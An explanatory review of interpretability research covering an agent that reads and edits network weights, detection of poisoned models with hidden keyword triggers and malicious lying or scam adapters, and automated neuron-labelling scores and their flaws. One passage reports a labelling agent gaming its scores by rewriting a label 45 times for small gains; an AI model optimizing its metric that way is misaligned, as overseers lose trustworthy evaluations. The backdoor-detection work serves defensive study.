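Astra found the copying heads in three trained language models that read text one character at a time. Takehi and colleagues had removed the embedding and unembedding matrices, which the full copying test uses, so Astra multiplied the remaining matrices instead. The MIT team credits this method to Elhage and colleagues and had not mentioned it in the prompt. According to Maier, Astra's list exactly matched the heads that measurements showed to be copying. Maier considers this the strongest part of the experiment because the researchers had an independent answer to compare with. Astra also named each model's training language correctly in all six attempts, but there were only three candidates and its stated confidence was between 48% and 62%.

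The car controller had to reverse before jumping a ramp, and it had failed in all 256 trials. Astra changed 3.5% of the controller's weights in one reply, and the car then succeeded in all 1,024 test trials. Those trials are very strong evidence that the edit worked, but they cover only one edit to one network. The task was not quite level 1, because Astra also saw a recording of a failed trial, and making that recording required running the controller.

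The experiment on Qwen3.5-0.8B attracted the most attention but provides the least evidence about level 1. This small language model tends to repeat itself until it runs out of tokens. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, 93% of its answers reached the 32,768-token limit. Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, reconstructed the repair from Astra's logs. Astra wrote four short passages of useful reasoning and a looping version of each. It ran all eight through the model and averaged the activations for each kind. The difference between the averages gave a direction *u* in which the activations move when the model loops.

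Astra then edited two MLP blocks. Each block adds a weighted sum of fixed vectors *w* to the residual stream, and Astra changed some of those vectors by the rule

*w* → *w* − α (*u* · *w*) *u*

The product *u* · *w* measures how far a vector pushes the model toward looping. With α = 1, the push disappears. With α = 6, the value Astra chose, a push of 2 toward looping becomes a push of 10 away from it. The edit covered 64 vectors of 1,024 numbers in each of two layers, a total of 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the model. The share of answers that reached the limit fell to 33%, and the score on MATH-500 rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. In Astra's own trials, removing a random direction hardly helped, which is good evidence that *u* is related to looping.

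All of this depended on running the model. By Barry's count, Astra used 28 forward passes in the search and most of the remaining passes to retest the finished edit. *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the edit is a special case of activation steering, an established method that pushes a model's activations along a chosen direction. It also notes that the prompt had mentioned looping as a possible problem. Astra spent eight hours searching for which vectors to change. Barry replaced that search with a standard optimization method that takes a few minutes, and matched Astra's score while changing an eighth as many weights.

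Takehi and colleagues had already acknowledged in their post that the edit removed an obstacle and added no mathematical ability. They tried the same task on Gemma 3 270M, a Google model that rarely loops, and its score rose from 6.8% to at most 7.7%.

### The flattering Gemma

Two of the MIT experiments used the same question, but only one allowed the network to be run. In the other, Takehi and colleagues gave Astra two versions of Gemma 3 270M and asked which one was sycophantic. Astra could analyze the weights with Python but could not run either model. It failed in all four attempts.

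The researchers then let Astra choose up to 16 texts and see each model's attention patterns on them, meaning which earlier tokens each token drew on. Astra still could not see the models' replies. This time it picked the sycophantic model in all three pairs.

The file of weights was as complete in the failed attempts as in the successful ones, since the attention patterns follow from the weights and the texts. The attempts differed in how much Astra had to search. A model's 270 million weights determine its response to every possible text, and very few of them may be relevant to flattery. If Astra picks a text in which a user asks for praise, for example, the attention patterns show how the model processes that request. For a model of this size, a system may therefore need level 2 to find a fact that level 1 already contains.

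The evidence for that interpretation is thin. Random guessing would get all three pairs right one time in eight. Four failures by one model also do not show that the task is impossible, since a better method might find sycophancy in the weights. On the other hand, the test was easier than a real audit. Astra knew which trait to look for and that exactly one of the two models had it, while an auditor usually has a single model and no such information.

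### Reading the difference that fine-tuning makes

Comparing a network with an earlier version of itself narrows the search. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished network, often to give it a particular behavior. Subtracting the old weights from the new ones leaves only what the fine-tuning changed:

Δ*W* = *W*<sub>after</sub> − *W*<sub>before</sub>

One way to read Δ*W* is to compare it with a known difference. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* builds a direction for a trait by fine-tuning one copy of a network to show the trait and another to show its opposite, then subtracting one set of weight changes from the other. Researchers can then measure the cosine similarity between this direction and a new Δ*W*, which is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. Checking a new network takes only arithmetic on its weights, but somebody first has to think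 of the trait and fine-tune the two copies. The method may therefore miss subtle kinds of misalignment that people cannot yet recognize.

Goworek and colleagues gave Astra the harder task of finding a tampered model by reading weights as plain text, without using code. They trained language models with 190 million weights and poisoned some of them so that a certain keyword made them write gibberish. When the poisoning was part of training from the start, Astra picked the poisoned model out of a pair in all 10 runs. When the researchers added it later by fine-tuning, Astra was right in 7 of 10 runs, and random guessing would do at least that well about 17% of the time. The fine-tuned model differed from the clean one only by small changes spread across all its weights.

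Even when Astra chose correctly, its explanation was wrong. In the model poisoned from the start, it noticed a few rare tokens whose weights showed signs of training, while the same weights in the clean model looked untouched. It mistook these tokens for the trigger, but they probably came from the gibberish, which the researchers had drawn at random from the whole vocabulary. For the fine-tuned model, Astra usually wrongly concluded that somebody had trained the model to stop early.

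The same team tested adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that store a fine-tuning change separately from the network. Two gave Qwen3.5-0.8B a harmless personality, and two made it lie or run a scam. Given one of each, Astra picked the malicious adapter in 23 of 32 trials. Guessing would do that well only about 1% of the time, but the four adapters allow only four such pairs, so an irrelevant difference between a few of them could also produce this score. When the malicious behavior appeared only after a keyword, Astra did no better than chance. It did not find the keyword or describe the behavior in any of 64 attempts.

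Running the network recovers much more of the content. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares a model's activations before and after fine-tuning on the first few tokens of random text. Adding the difference back into the model's activations made the model write text that resembled the fine-tuning data. The random text was unrelated to that data, so level 2 was enough and the researchers didn't have to guess the topic first.

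Agents do better at level 1 when they can use code and the questions suit calculation. On WeightBench's ten reading tasks, GPT-6.1-sol averaged 0.928 out of 1 and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.744. The tasks include naming what a small network was trained to do, locating a known type of attention head, and recovering the concept that a fine-tuning run taught. The averages don't show how well the agents did at recovering the concept. In a separate set of tasks, agents had to judge whether a network lacked an ability or had it but could not use it. The three Claude models scored about 0.5, roughly what guessing would give.

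Level 1 has therefore produced a full account of behavior only for networks of about 20,000 weights that a language model had written as programs. For trained networks of that size, it has revealed the layout of a game but little about how the network plays it. At 7.2 million weights, Astra could locate every copying head because researchers had already worked out what copying looks like in a matrix. In the tests on language models with 190 million weights or more, Astra sometimes identified the tampered model but could not explain what the tampering did.

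## Labelling neurons and scoring the labels by prediction

A calculation from the weights can show exactly when a neuron is active without showing what its inputs stand for. Running the network on text shows which words and passages activate the neuron, but someone still has to describe the pattern and test the description. When OpenAI labelled the neurons of GPT-2 in 2023, it used language models for both tasks. The approach is a direct attempt to satisfy P3, the premise that researchers can check results against the network itself. Predictions made from a label can be compared with the neuron's actual activations, so nobody has to judge the label by eye.

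### Explain, simulate, score

OpenAI credits Nick Cammarata with the idea of having GPT-4 explain neurons, and William Saunders with the scoring method. The procedure has four steps:

1. Researchers run the subject network on a large collection of texts and record the neuron's activation at every token.
2. The explainer reads passages that activate the neuron, along with the activations, and writes a short label.
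3. A second model, the simulator, reads the label and some passages without their activations. It predicts how active the neuron will be at each token.
4. Researchers calculate the correlation between the predictions and the true activations.

The idea is that a good label should let a reader who has never seen the neuron predict what it does. The measure is Pearson's correlation coefficient. If *a*ᵢ is the true activation at token *i*, *s*ᵢ is the simulated one, and *ā* and *s̄* are their averages, then

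*r* = Σ(*a*ᵢ − *ā*)(*s*ᵢ − *s̄*) / √[Σ(*a*ᵢ − *ā*)² × Σ(*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)²]

The score is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the true activations, and around 0 if the two are unrelated.

Suppose the explainer has labelled a neuron "names of cities", and the test passage is "We toured Paris by taxi":

| | We | toured | Paris | by | taxi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True activation | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 4 |
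| Predicted activation | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The averages are 2.4 and 2. The numerator is 56. The two sums of squares are 51.2 and 80, so the denominator is √(51.2 × 80) = √4,096 = 64. The score is 56/64 = 0.875.

That is a high score for a label that misses one of the two things that activate the neuron. Large activations affect the correlation most, so a label that named only taxis would have scored 0.25. The correlation also ignores scale, so predicting 10 instead of 8 does not lower the score. If the passage had stopped at "Paris", the city label would have scored a perfect 1.

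The score therefore depends heavily on which passages are used for the test. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* that researchers usually mix the passages that activate a unit most strongly with passages picked at random. They accept the resulting bias because simulating hundreds of passages for every unit would take a lot of compute. Such a test can easily miss a weak second cause of activation, because the top passages mostly show the strongest cause and few random passages activate the unit at all.

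The 2023 results, now mainly of historical interest, came from GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. For 5,203 of the network's 307,200 neurons, or 1.7%, GPT-4's explanation accounted for more than half of the variation in the neuron's activations. The share of variation explained is the square of the correlation, so the threshold was a score of about 0.71, which the city label would have exceeded. Leo Gao, a member of the team, noticed that the explanations tended to be too broad. The many low scores were harder to interpret, because a neuron may have no short description, the explainer may have missed it, or the simulator may have failed to apply a correct label.

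Besides passages from the outside world (access level 3), the method needs a simulator that knows what a city is.

### Asking yes-or-no questions

Simulation is slow because the second model has to predict a number for every token. Paulo and colleagues argued that most of this effort is unnecessary for SAE features, which are almost always inactive. By their estimate, the passages that activate a feature make up less than 0.01% of the relevant ones. It therefore matters more whether a feature is active than how active it is, and a label should distinguish passages that activate the feature from those that don't.

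Their detection score tests this directly. Given the label and a passage, a language model predicts whether the passage activates the feature. The fuzzing score works on single tokens. The model gets a passage with some tokens marked and predicts whether the marks are in the right places. For the neuron above, the model would judge the whole sentence in detection, and whether "Paris" or "toured" was a correct mark in fuzzing.

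The two scores reveal different mistakes. For example, a feature might be active on "bank" only in passages about rivers but be labelled "the word *bank*". This label scores well on fuzzing, because the marked word in each active passage is "bank", but worse on detection, because passages about money also contain the word. Paulo and colleagues recommend using both scores, since a label that scores much higher on fuzzing than on detection has probably captured the token but not its context.

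They also introduced an embedding score, which is the fastest. A small model turns the label and each passage into lists of numbers, and the score is the chance that a random active passage lies closer to the label than a random inactive one. A fourth method, surprisal scoring, measures how much more the label helps a language model predict the text of active passages than inactive ones. Its scores agreed least with those of the other methods.

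These methods made labelling cheap enough for whole dictionaries of features. Paulo and colleagues put the cost of a million labels at $200. They gave 40 short passages per feature to their explainer, Llama 3.1 70B. When they used only the passages that activated the feature most strongly, the labels were concise but often failed to cover weaker activations. When they drew passages evenly from the whole range of activation strengths, some labels became too vague to be useful.

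The features they could label also depended on the collection of texts. They ran 10 million tokens of web text through Gemma 2 9B, with an SAE of 131,000 features. On average, 15% of the features in a layer never became active, and 30% did so no more than 200 times. When they switched to a collection closer to the SAE's training data, only 1% never became active. An agent with only the first collection could easily have mistaken thousands of working features for dead ones.

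### Labels for what a unit does

A label can also describe a unit's effect on the network's output, which the 2023 explanations left out. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words connected with reputation. They could not find a simple description of the inputs that trigger it, and its detection score was only 0.6. Its effect is easy to describe, however, and they call such a unit an output feature.

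They give two reasons for describing these features by their effects. The first is that an explainer has to approximate everything the network computed before a late feature to say what triggers it. This will become harder as subject networks become more capable, but the feature's effect may still be simple. The second is that an effect is causal evidence. Someone who wants to steer a model needs to know what happens when they change the feature, and earlier work had found that the usual scores predict this poorly.

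Intervention scoring tests a label for an effect. The subject network continues a set of prompts twice, once normally and once with the feature altered. A scorer reads each continuation and estimates how likely the label *z* is as a description. The score is the average of

log *p*(*z* | altered text) − log *p*(*z* | normal text)

If the scorer gives the label "words about reputation" a probability of 0.02 after the altered text and 0.005 after the normal text, that pair contributes log 4, or about 1.4. A strong enough intervention can make a model repeat one word forever, which is easy to describe, so Paulo and colleagues compare only interventions that change the model's predictions by the same amount.

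This test can work at level 2 because an agent could invent the prompts and would not need a collection of passages in which the feature is active.

### Fifty features of Gemma-2

In 2026 Parkhamchuk and Payne checked by hand how good automatic labels are. They took the first 50 features from an SAE trained on one layer of Gemma-2-2B and labelled them with Delphi, a widely used library from EleutherAI, the research group to which Paulo and most of his co-authors belong. They wanted each label to cover most of the feature's activations in one or two sentences, hold up on edge cases, have clear boundaries, and mention any clear effect on the output. Nineteen of the 50 labels, or 38%, failed:

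| Problem | Labels | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 | A long list of tokens that missed a link to paragraph breaks |
| Described triggers when the feature is about the output | 7 | Missed that a feature anticipates words related to applications |
| Factually wrong | 2 | "Short substrings", for tokens that end in "u" |
| Unclear or too long | 3 | 89 words for a pattern that takes 14 |

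With only 50 features, the failure rate for the whole layer could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to a half.

They then built an agent on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, to fix these problems. The agent could look at weak activations as well as strong ones, write its own test sentences, and amplify or suppress a feature while the model under study generated text. One feature seemed to respond to "video". The agent wrote sentences about music videos, found that they did not activate the feature, and concluded that it responds to recorded evidence.

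The agent fixed several of the labels that Delphi had got wrong, but its scores were no better overall. Parkhamchuk and Payne also asked experienced interpretability researchers to label features with the tools on Neuronpedia. On the 27 features that all three had labelled, the average scores were as follows:

| Score | Human experts | Agent | Delphi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 58.0% | 80.9% | 85.1% |
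| Fuzzing | 58.9% | 76.5% | 78.8% |
| Embedding | 85.9% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Average of the three | 67.6% | 81.6% | 83.8% |
| Features won | 1 | 13 | 13 |

Parkhamchuk and Payne's headline comparison is 58% for the experts against 82% and 84% for the other two methods, but the experts' figure is a detection score and the other two are averages. On the same measure, the gap is about 14 to 16 points, which is still large.

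Almost all of the gap between the experts and the others comes from detection and fuzzing, where Claude Haiku 4.5 had to apply each label as a rule. The experts came within two points of the others on the embedding score, which measures only how similar a label is to the passages. So the experts' labels were about the right subject but worked less well when a small model had to apply them.

For example, Delphi labelled one feature "The phrase 'so far'", and that label scored 97.5% on detection. The experts found that the feature also responds to "thus far" and "to date", and they specified which word in each phrase activates it, but their label scored 59%. Another of their labels, about grammatical words used in nonstandard ways, scored 30.5%, although people testing it by hand had used it to predict activations correctly. Random guessing would score about 50%, so the scorer, Haiku, was probably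 applying this label backwards.

Parkhamchuk and Payne think the experts' labels are better and score lower because they are more careful. A feature's strongest activations often look tidy, but more than 98% of its activations are weaker and much noisier. A label that covers these needs qualifications, which they think make the scorer's predictions less accurate. Their evidence is suggestive, but they judge the labels by the same five criteria the experts were trying to meet. Nobody has independently established the correct labels for these features, and some of the experts' qualifications may be wrong. Giving the same labels to a stronger scorer, or to people, would help to show whether a low score is due to the label or the scorer.

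They also suggest that the scores are limited because many SAE features have no clean one-sentence description. The best scores averaged 91.6% for features that respond mostly to a single token and 76.7% for the most diffuse ones, with five features in each group. However, a simple script beat both Delphi and the agent by trying several ways of writing a label and keeping the highest-scoring one, so higher scores were still possible without investigating the features any further.

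The agent also learned to optimize for its scores. On one feature it tested four theories and then rewrote its label 45 times to gain two percentage points. It rarely used the tool for amplifying features, because describing a feature's effect on the output did not raise its detection or fuzzing score. About 15% of the features needed such a description, and every automatic method mislabelled them. A stronger model might use its freedom better, as Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's agent did with two of the models they tried. But Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent already cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature, thousands of times as much as Paulo and colleagues' labels.

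### "Already clean"

Researchers turned to SAE features because neurons seemed too mixed to label. In October 2026 Cammarata, by then at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that they had given up on neurons too early. His essay reports preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model from Alibaba. Neurons in such a model can take positive or negative values, and a "neuron pole" is one of these two sides. In these audits, roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

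Cammarata contrasts these figures with the 1.7% from the project he had started at OpenAI. Between the two results nearly everything changed, including the meaning of success:

| | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Network | GPT-2 XL | Qwen3-32B |
| Unit | Neuron | Neuron pole |
| What counts as success | The label predicts over half of the variation in activations | The pole has one main job |
| Share that succeed | 1.7% | About 90% |

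A neuron that does one thing when its activation is positive and something unrelated when it is negative has two clean poles. A pole can have one main function and still score badly on simulation if its label does not predict how strongly it responds. The figures do not show that neurons became 50 times easier to understand in three years.

Cammarata says that the 90% depends on where one sets the cutoffs, and that he included a number partly because early reviewers felt lost without one. When one counts weaker activations, a neuron seems to respond to more related things. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. It also activated in some places that seemed unrelated, but the next word in those places turned out to be "boat". The tool had used only the words before each token, so it missed the neuron's effect on the output,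 much as Delphi did with output features.

We could say the neuron in the Paris example responds to one subject or two, depending on whether we count taxis as part of city life. The activations are the same either way, so someone has to judge which subjects belong together.

### Why Cammarata changed his mind

Cammarata's best evidence comes from InceptionV1, an image network in which almost none of the last-layer neurons were easy to interpret. Researchers attributed this to superposition, but Cammarata thinks the network's architecture was the cause. He retrained the network with later improvements to the design, keeping its size and training data the same, and reports that 99–100% of the last-layer neurons became easy to interpret.

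He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest versions covered broader categories, such as cars in general, where a larger network had separate neurons for many kinds of car. The superposition hypothesis holds that a shortage of neurons causes the mixing, so it predicts that the smallest versions would mix unrelated things the most. This is a real test of the hypothesis, but it covers one family of image networks and relies on Cammarata's judgement of what is easy to interpret.

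Cammarata then reconsiders the examples that had persuaded the field. A famous InceptionV1 neuron responds to both cats and cars, and he now thinks it detects a V shape common to both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review. In 2019, he and Olah found a car detector that seemed to spread its signal over several unrelated dog neurons, and they assumed that later neurons recovered the car signal from this combination. Cammarata now says that no later neuron does so, and that he knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

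For language models, he proposes that neurons grow by "recursive generalization", repeatedly adding functions related to the ones they already have. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it mixed unrelated things. Frozen weights do not record this history, so a researcher who has only the final network has to guess at the connection or find earlier versions of it.

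If Cammarata is right, labelling becomes somewhat more confined, because researchers could study the network's own neurons without first training an SAE on text. They would still need passages to find out what each neuron responds to.

### What the critics dispute

The essay drew both praise and strong objections. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, found it interesting but thought it did not much change the overall picture, *Media Monitor* reports. He also thinks it stretches the word "readable" too far, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026). Nanda's team had moved away from ambitious reverse engineering before the essay appeared. In December 2025, it announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it would try to solve practical safety problems directly and measure its progress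 on them. By that standard, a network full of readable neurons matters only if it helps someone do a task they could not do before.

Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and said that it makes the underlying problems no easier. Calling it a hunch is harsh on the image experiments, in which Cammarata changed the architecture and compared the results, but fairer to the claims about language models, which rest on preliminary audits. Cammarata calls the whole essay a working hypothesis and has promised a companion paper with technical results. Goodfire also has a commercial interest in how people receive the work. The Information reported in *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* that OpenAI had discussed buying or partnering with Goodfire, and that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's research.

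Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. His figure is so far below 90% probably because he has a different kind of understanding in mind. *Returning to ARC* describes ARC's aim as finding mechanistic explanations of a network's behavior and using them to detect misalignment. A label for the "do it yourself" neuron describes when it is active, not how it and thousands of other neurons together produce an answer. Someone could therefore label every neuron correctly and still be unable to predict what the network will do.

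Cammarata accepts part of this. He told MIT Technology Review that some readers had taken his claims too far, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. The unexplained remainder could also be important. In a network with a million neurons, each with two poles, an unexplained 2–4% would be 40,000 to 80,000 poles. An auditor looking for a rare hidden behavior could not assume that it lies among the explained ones.

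## When a score says little about the explanation

A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. A bathroom scale that always reads five kilograms too high is reliable but not valid. P3 needs prediction scores that are both reliable and valid, because an agent that labels features by itself has to trust them.

Researchers use these scores as evidence that a label describes its feature, and also that the feature reflects something the network learned in training. People assume the second claim when they compare SAEs by how well their features score. But a score can be valid evidence for the first claim while being no use as evidence for the second.

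### Labels for a network that has learned nothing

If high scores showed that an SAE had found something learned, they should fall when the network has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They trained SAEs on five versions of each model:

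| Version | What the researchers did |
|---|---|
| Trained | Left the network as it was |
| Initial | Used the weights from before the first training step |
| Randomized | Replaced every weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance |
| Randomized, embeddings kept | Did the same, but kept the trained embedding and unembedding matrices |
| Noise control | Kept the trained weights, but gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared |

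In the noise control, the word "cat" enters the network as different numbers each time, so the network's features have no consistent pattern to describe. Labels for these features should score no better than chance.

The researchers drew 100 features at random from each SAE. Llama 3.1 70B wrote the labels and then did the fuzzing test, judging whether marked tokens fit each label. In the largest model, the scores for the randomized networks overlapped with those for the trained one, while the noise control stayed near chance. The test could therefore detect that a feature had no pattern, but not that the network had learned nothing. The gap in scores between trained and random networks was wider in the smallest models, and earlier work on one-layer transformers had found that the scores differed. So the problem gets worse with size, at least up to 6.9 billion weights.

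The features suggest why. Before training, one feature in the largest model is active on the word "papers", whether the text is about essays, abrasive papers or a driver's documents. Its label begins with 'The word "papers"', which any scorer can apply. The network can have such a feature without training because "papers" always enters it as the same list of numbers.

Heap and colleagues then measured how many different tokens each feature responds to. If *p*ₜ is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token *t* in its top passages, the token entropy is

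*H* = −Σ *p*ₜ log₂ *p*ₜ

A feature that is active only on "papers" has an entropy of 0, and one whose activation spreads evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained networks, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers hold more abstract features. In the random networks it tended to stay lower, and in the noise control it was high throughout. A feature with high entropy can therefore represent either an abstract concept or a jumble of tokens. But only the trained networks had features with both high entropy and a high score, where one label fitted many different words. Heap and colleagues call this analysis preliminary and say that entropy does not measure abstractness directly.

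There is a reasonable reply on behalf of the scores: a random network still preserves structure in its input. Suppose an input *x* combines a few active items out of many, so that *x* = *Dz*, where *z* is mostly zeros and the columns of *D* are the items' directions. A layer that multiplies *x* by a random matrix *W* produces

*Wx* = (*WD*)*z*

The same few items are active and only their directions have changed, so an SAE may still find them. In some toy experiments, small random networks even seemed to make the structure sparser. On this view, the SAE and the label are both correct, because the feature does respond to "papers".

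The reply supports using the score to test whether a label fits. It does not help someone who wants to know what the network learned in training, because an agent could report thousands of high-scoring features that mostly describe English vocabulary. Heap and colleagues leave open whether SAEs find more than this in trained networks, but they claim that average scores cannot show it.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) did the reverse, keeping the trained network and making part of the SAE random. Their random baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs, but the baseline that came closest is less random than it seems. Each feature direction starts at random and must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. That allows it a similarity of about 0.6 with a useful direction, whereas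 two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions would have a similarity near 0. The SAE can also learn when each feature should be active.

### Passing the test by counting marks

Sometimes the way researchers build a test gives away the answers. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined 1,001 fuzzing tests that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 features of GPT-2 Small. A typical test has 20 passages in which the feature is active and five in which it is not. The software marked tokens in the two kinds of passage by different rules:

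- In an active passage, it marked every token whose activation was at least 30% of the passage's highest.
- In an inactive passage, it marked tokens at random. To decide how many, it took the average number of active tokens in the active passages and rounded up.

Suppose each active passage has two active tokens, with activations of 8 and 2. The second token isn't marked because its activation is only 25% of the first's, so each active passage gets one mark, while each inactive passage gets two. Someone who knows this can say "no" whenever there are two marks and answer every question correctly without reading the label. In the actual tests, inactive passages had 3.6 marks on average and active ones had 1.9.

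Chen measured success by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of correct answers on active passages and the share on inactive ones, so guessing scores 0.5. Chen gave a mark-counting rule the number of marks that inactive passages carry, and the rule scored 0.969. The language models originally tested scored 0.838.

Because the models were not told this number, Chen also tried a rule that uses only the marks in a test and answers "yes" for every passage with fewer than the maximum. On 500 further features, the rule scored 0.902 and the language models scored 0.844. On 27 tests of a Gemma model, the comparison was inconclusive. Neuronpedia had not stored the marks, so Chen reconstructed them. The same software also reproduced the stored order of the passages, which is good evidence that the reconstruction is right.

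Simulation tests can have a similar flaw. Neuronpedia cuts its stored passages to 17 tokens around the feature's highest activation, and in 91.3% of active passages the peak is on the middle token. A rule that always predicts 1 for the middle token and 0 for the others reached an average correlation of 0.732.

In the taxi passage, "We toured Paris by taxi", the middle token is "Paris", so the rule predicts 0, 0, 1, 0, 0. The predictions from the label "names of cities" differ from these only in scale, so the rule also scores 0.875. Because the rule doesn't use the label, it would get the same score if the label were "types of cheese".

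### Whether the scorers took the shortcut

Chen's other results are more favorable to the scores. When Chen gave the inactive passages the same patterns of marks as the active ones, the counting rule's score fell to 0.499, which is chance. Llama 3.1 70B, one of the two original scorers, had scored 0.861 on the original items, and its score changed by only 0.001, so it had evidently not been counting marks.

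Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, the other scorer, may have relied on whether the middle token was marked. It accepted active passages 24 percentage points less often when that token was unmarked. Such passages may be harder to judge, but Llama's acceptance rate differed by less than four points between the marked and unmarked cases.

Chen also built a fairer simulation test from ordinary web text, cutting 64-token windows at random positions so that the peak could fall anywhere. On this test, the middle-token rule scored 0.003. Chen then tested Jev, a commercial model that chooses among listed answers instead of writing text. Over 49 features, Jev's average correlation was 0.331 with the real labels and 0.013 with labels shuffled between features. An open 8-billion-weight Llama model scored 0.194 with the real labels and 0.019 with the shuffled ones. The labels therefore contain some information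 about the features that scorers can use, but not much, since a correlation of 0.331 accounts for about 11% of the variation in activations.

Published rankings could still be right even if the scores are too high, as long as the shortcut raises all the scores equally. Chen did not find any published ranking to be wrong. In the one comparison of two SAEs that Chen could rescore, removing the cue from the marks changed a published gap of 0.03 by only 0.004. The evidence is weaker for rankings of individual features. Jev's scores on the stored passages and on the new windows gave similar rankings, but the test for distorted rankings could have missed a distortion in the real data. When Chen deliberately gave half the features a middle-token cue, the test never detected it in 200 attempts.

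### Labels that cover too much

A scorer can read a label carefully and still give a bad one full marks. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, imagine a neuron that responds to pets and a test set of six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Three possible labels score as follows:

| Label | Share of the active images that the label covers (recall) | Share of the label's images that activate the neuron (precision) | Images in both groups, divided by images in either |
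|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

"Pet" scores the same as "animal" on recall and the same as "dog" on precision, so only the last measure singles out the right answer. Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two checks on a measure. They make a correct label too narrow by deleting half of its cases, or too broad by adding extra ones, and see whether the score drops. Five of the 18 measures they tested passed both. Pearson's correlation was one of the five, but it failed when they calculated it on a mixture of top passages and random ones, as OpenAI had done in 2023.

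Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, explain the failure with a neuron that is active only on "2000" and carries the label "year 2000 and 2001". Half of the label is wrong. OpenAI's test used five top passages and five random ones, and only a passage containing "2001" would expose the mistake. If one passage in 1,000 contains it, the chance that at least one of the five random passages does is

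1 − 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.5%

So this label could get a perfect score more than 99% of the time.

Huang and colleagues tested 300 of OpenAI's neuron labels, all with scores of at least 0.8. For each label, they had a language model write sentences containing things the label named, and they searched a large body of text for whatever else activated the neuron. Precision averaged 0.64 and recall 0.50. One neuron labeled "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" in one sentence but not to "Thursday" in another.

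The test counted any activation above zero, while OpenAI's labels mainly described strong activations, which may explain part of the low recall. It cannot explain the low precision, because counting weak activations makes it easier for a named word to pass. About a third of what the labels named did not activate the neuron at all.

The same researchers also tested whether the labels identify neurons that the network uses. For example, they would run the network on the prompt "The year after 2023 is", but replace some neurons' activations with their values from "The year after 2000 is". If those neurons represent the year, the network should now answer 2001. In tests of this kind on numbers, verbs, times and places, they chose the neurons whose labels for the concept had the highest scores. Except for numbers, swapping these neurons worked about as well as swapping neurons chosen at random.

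Choosing neurons by how closely their activations tracked the concept worked much better, so there were useful neurons that the labels had not identified. Even then, it took hundreds of neurons to produce the effect, and the researchers found no task on which changing a single neuron was enough. The poor results are therefore partly due to using neurons as the unit. Still, using OpenAI's labels to decide which weights to edit would usually have worked no better than picking at random.

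### Scoring the same feature again

These problems all concern validity. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) studied reliability, which they regard as a precondition for validity. They scored features of Pythia-160M and of Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model, while varying one part of the procedure at a time: four collections of text, five random draws of passages, two explainers, three paraphrases of each label and three SAE designs.

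They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC):

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

The variance between features measures how much scores differ from one feature to another, and the variance within features measures how much one feature's score changes when the scoring is repeated. If these are 0.03 and 0.01, the ICC is 0.03/(0.03 + 0.01) = 0.75, and most of the variance in the scores comes from differences between features. If the variance within features rises to 0.09, the ICC falls to 0.25. Van der Ben and colleagues treat values below 0.5 as poor.

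Simulation scores on Pythia-160M had an ICC of 0.86 when only the wording of the label changed, so the scores depended on the label's meaning rather than its exact words. With different passages, the ICC was −0.02, which means the scores did not separate the features at all (sample estimates can fall slightly below zero). Fuzzing scores were unreliable even under rewording, with an ICC of 0.24.

For one feature, five draws of passages led to five nearly identical labels, yet the simulation score ranged from −0.177 to 0.729. Comparing the labels would not have revealed this variation, which also makes it hard to pick out the best features by score. Except on fuzzing, the ten highest-scoring features in one draw overlapped with the top ten in another about as much as expected by chance.

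The researchers also calculated how much of the variation in scores came from each of the five things they varied. SAE design accounted for at most 3% in seven of the eight combinations of model and score, and 15% in the eighth. Text, passages, explainer and wording accounted for the rest. If two papers report different scores for two SAEs, the difference may therefore come from their procedures rather than from the SAEs.

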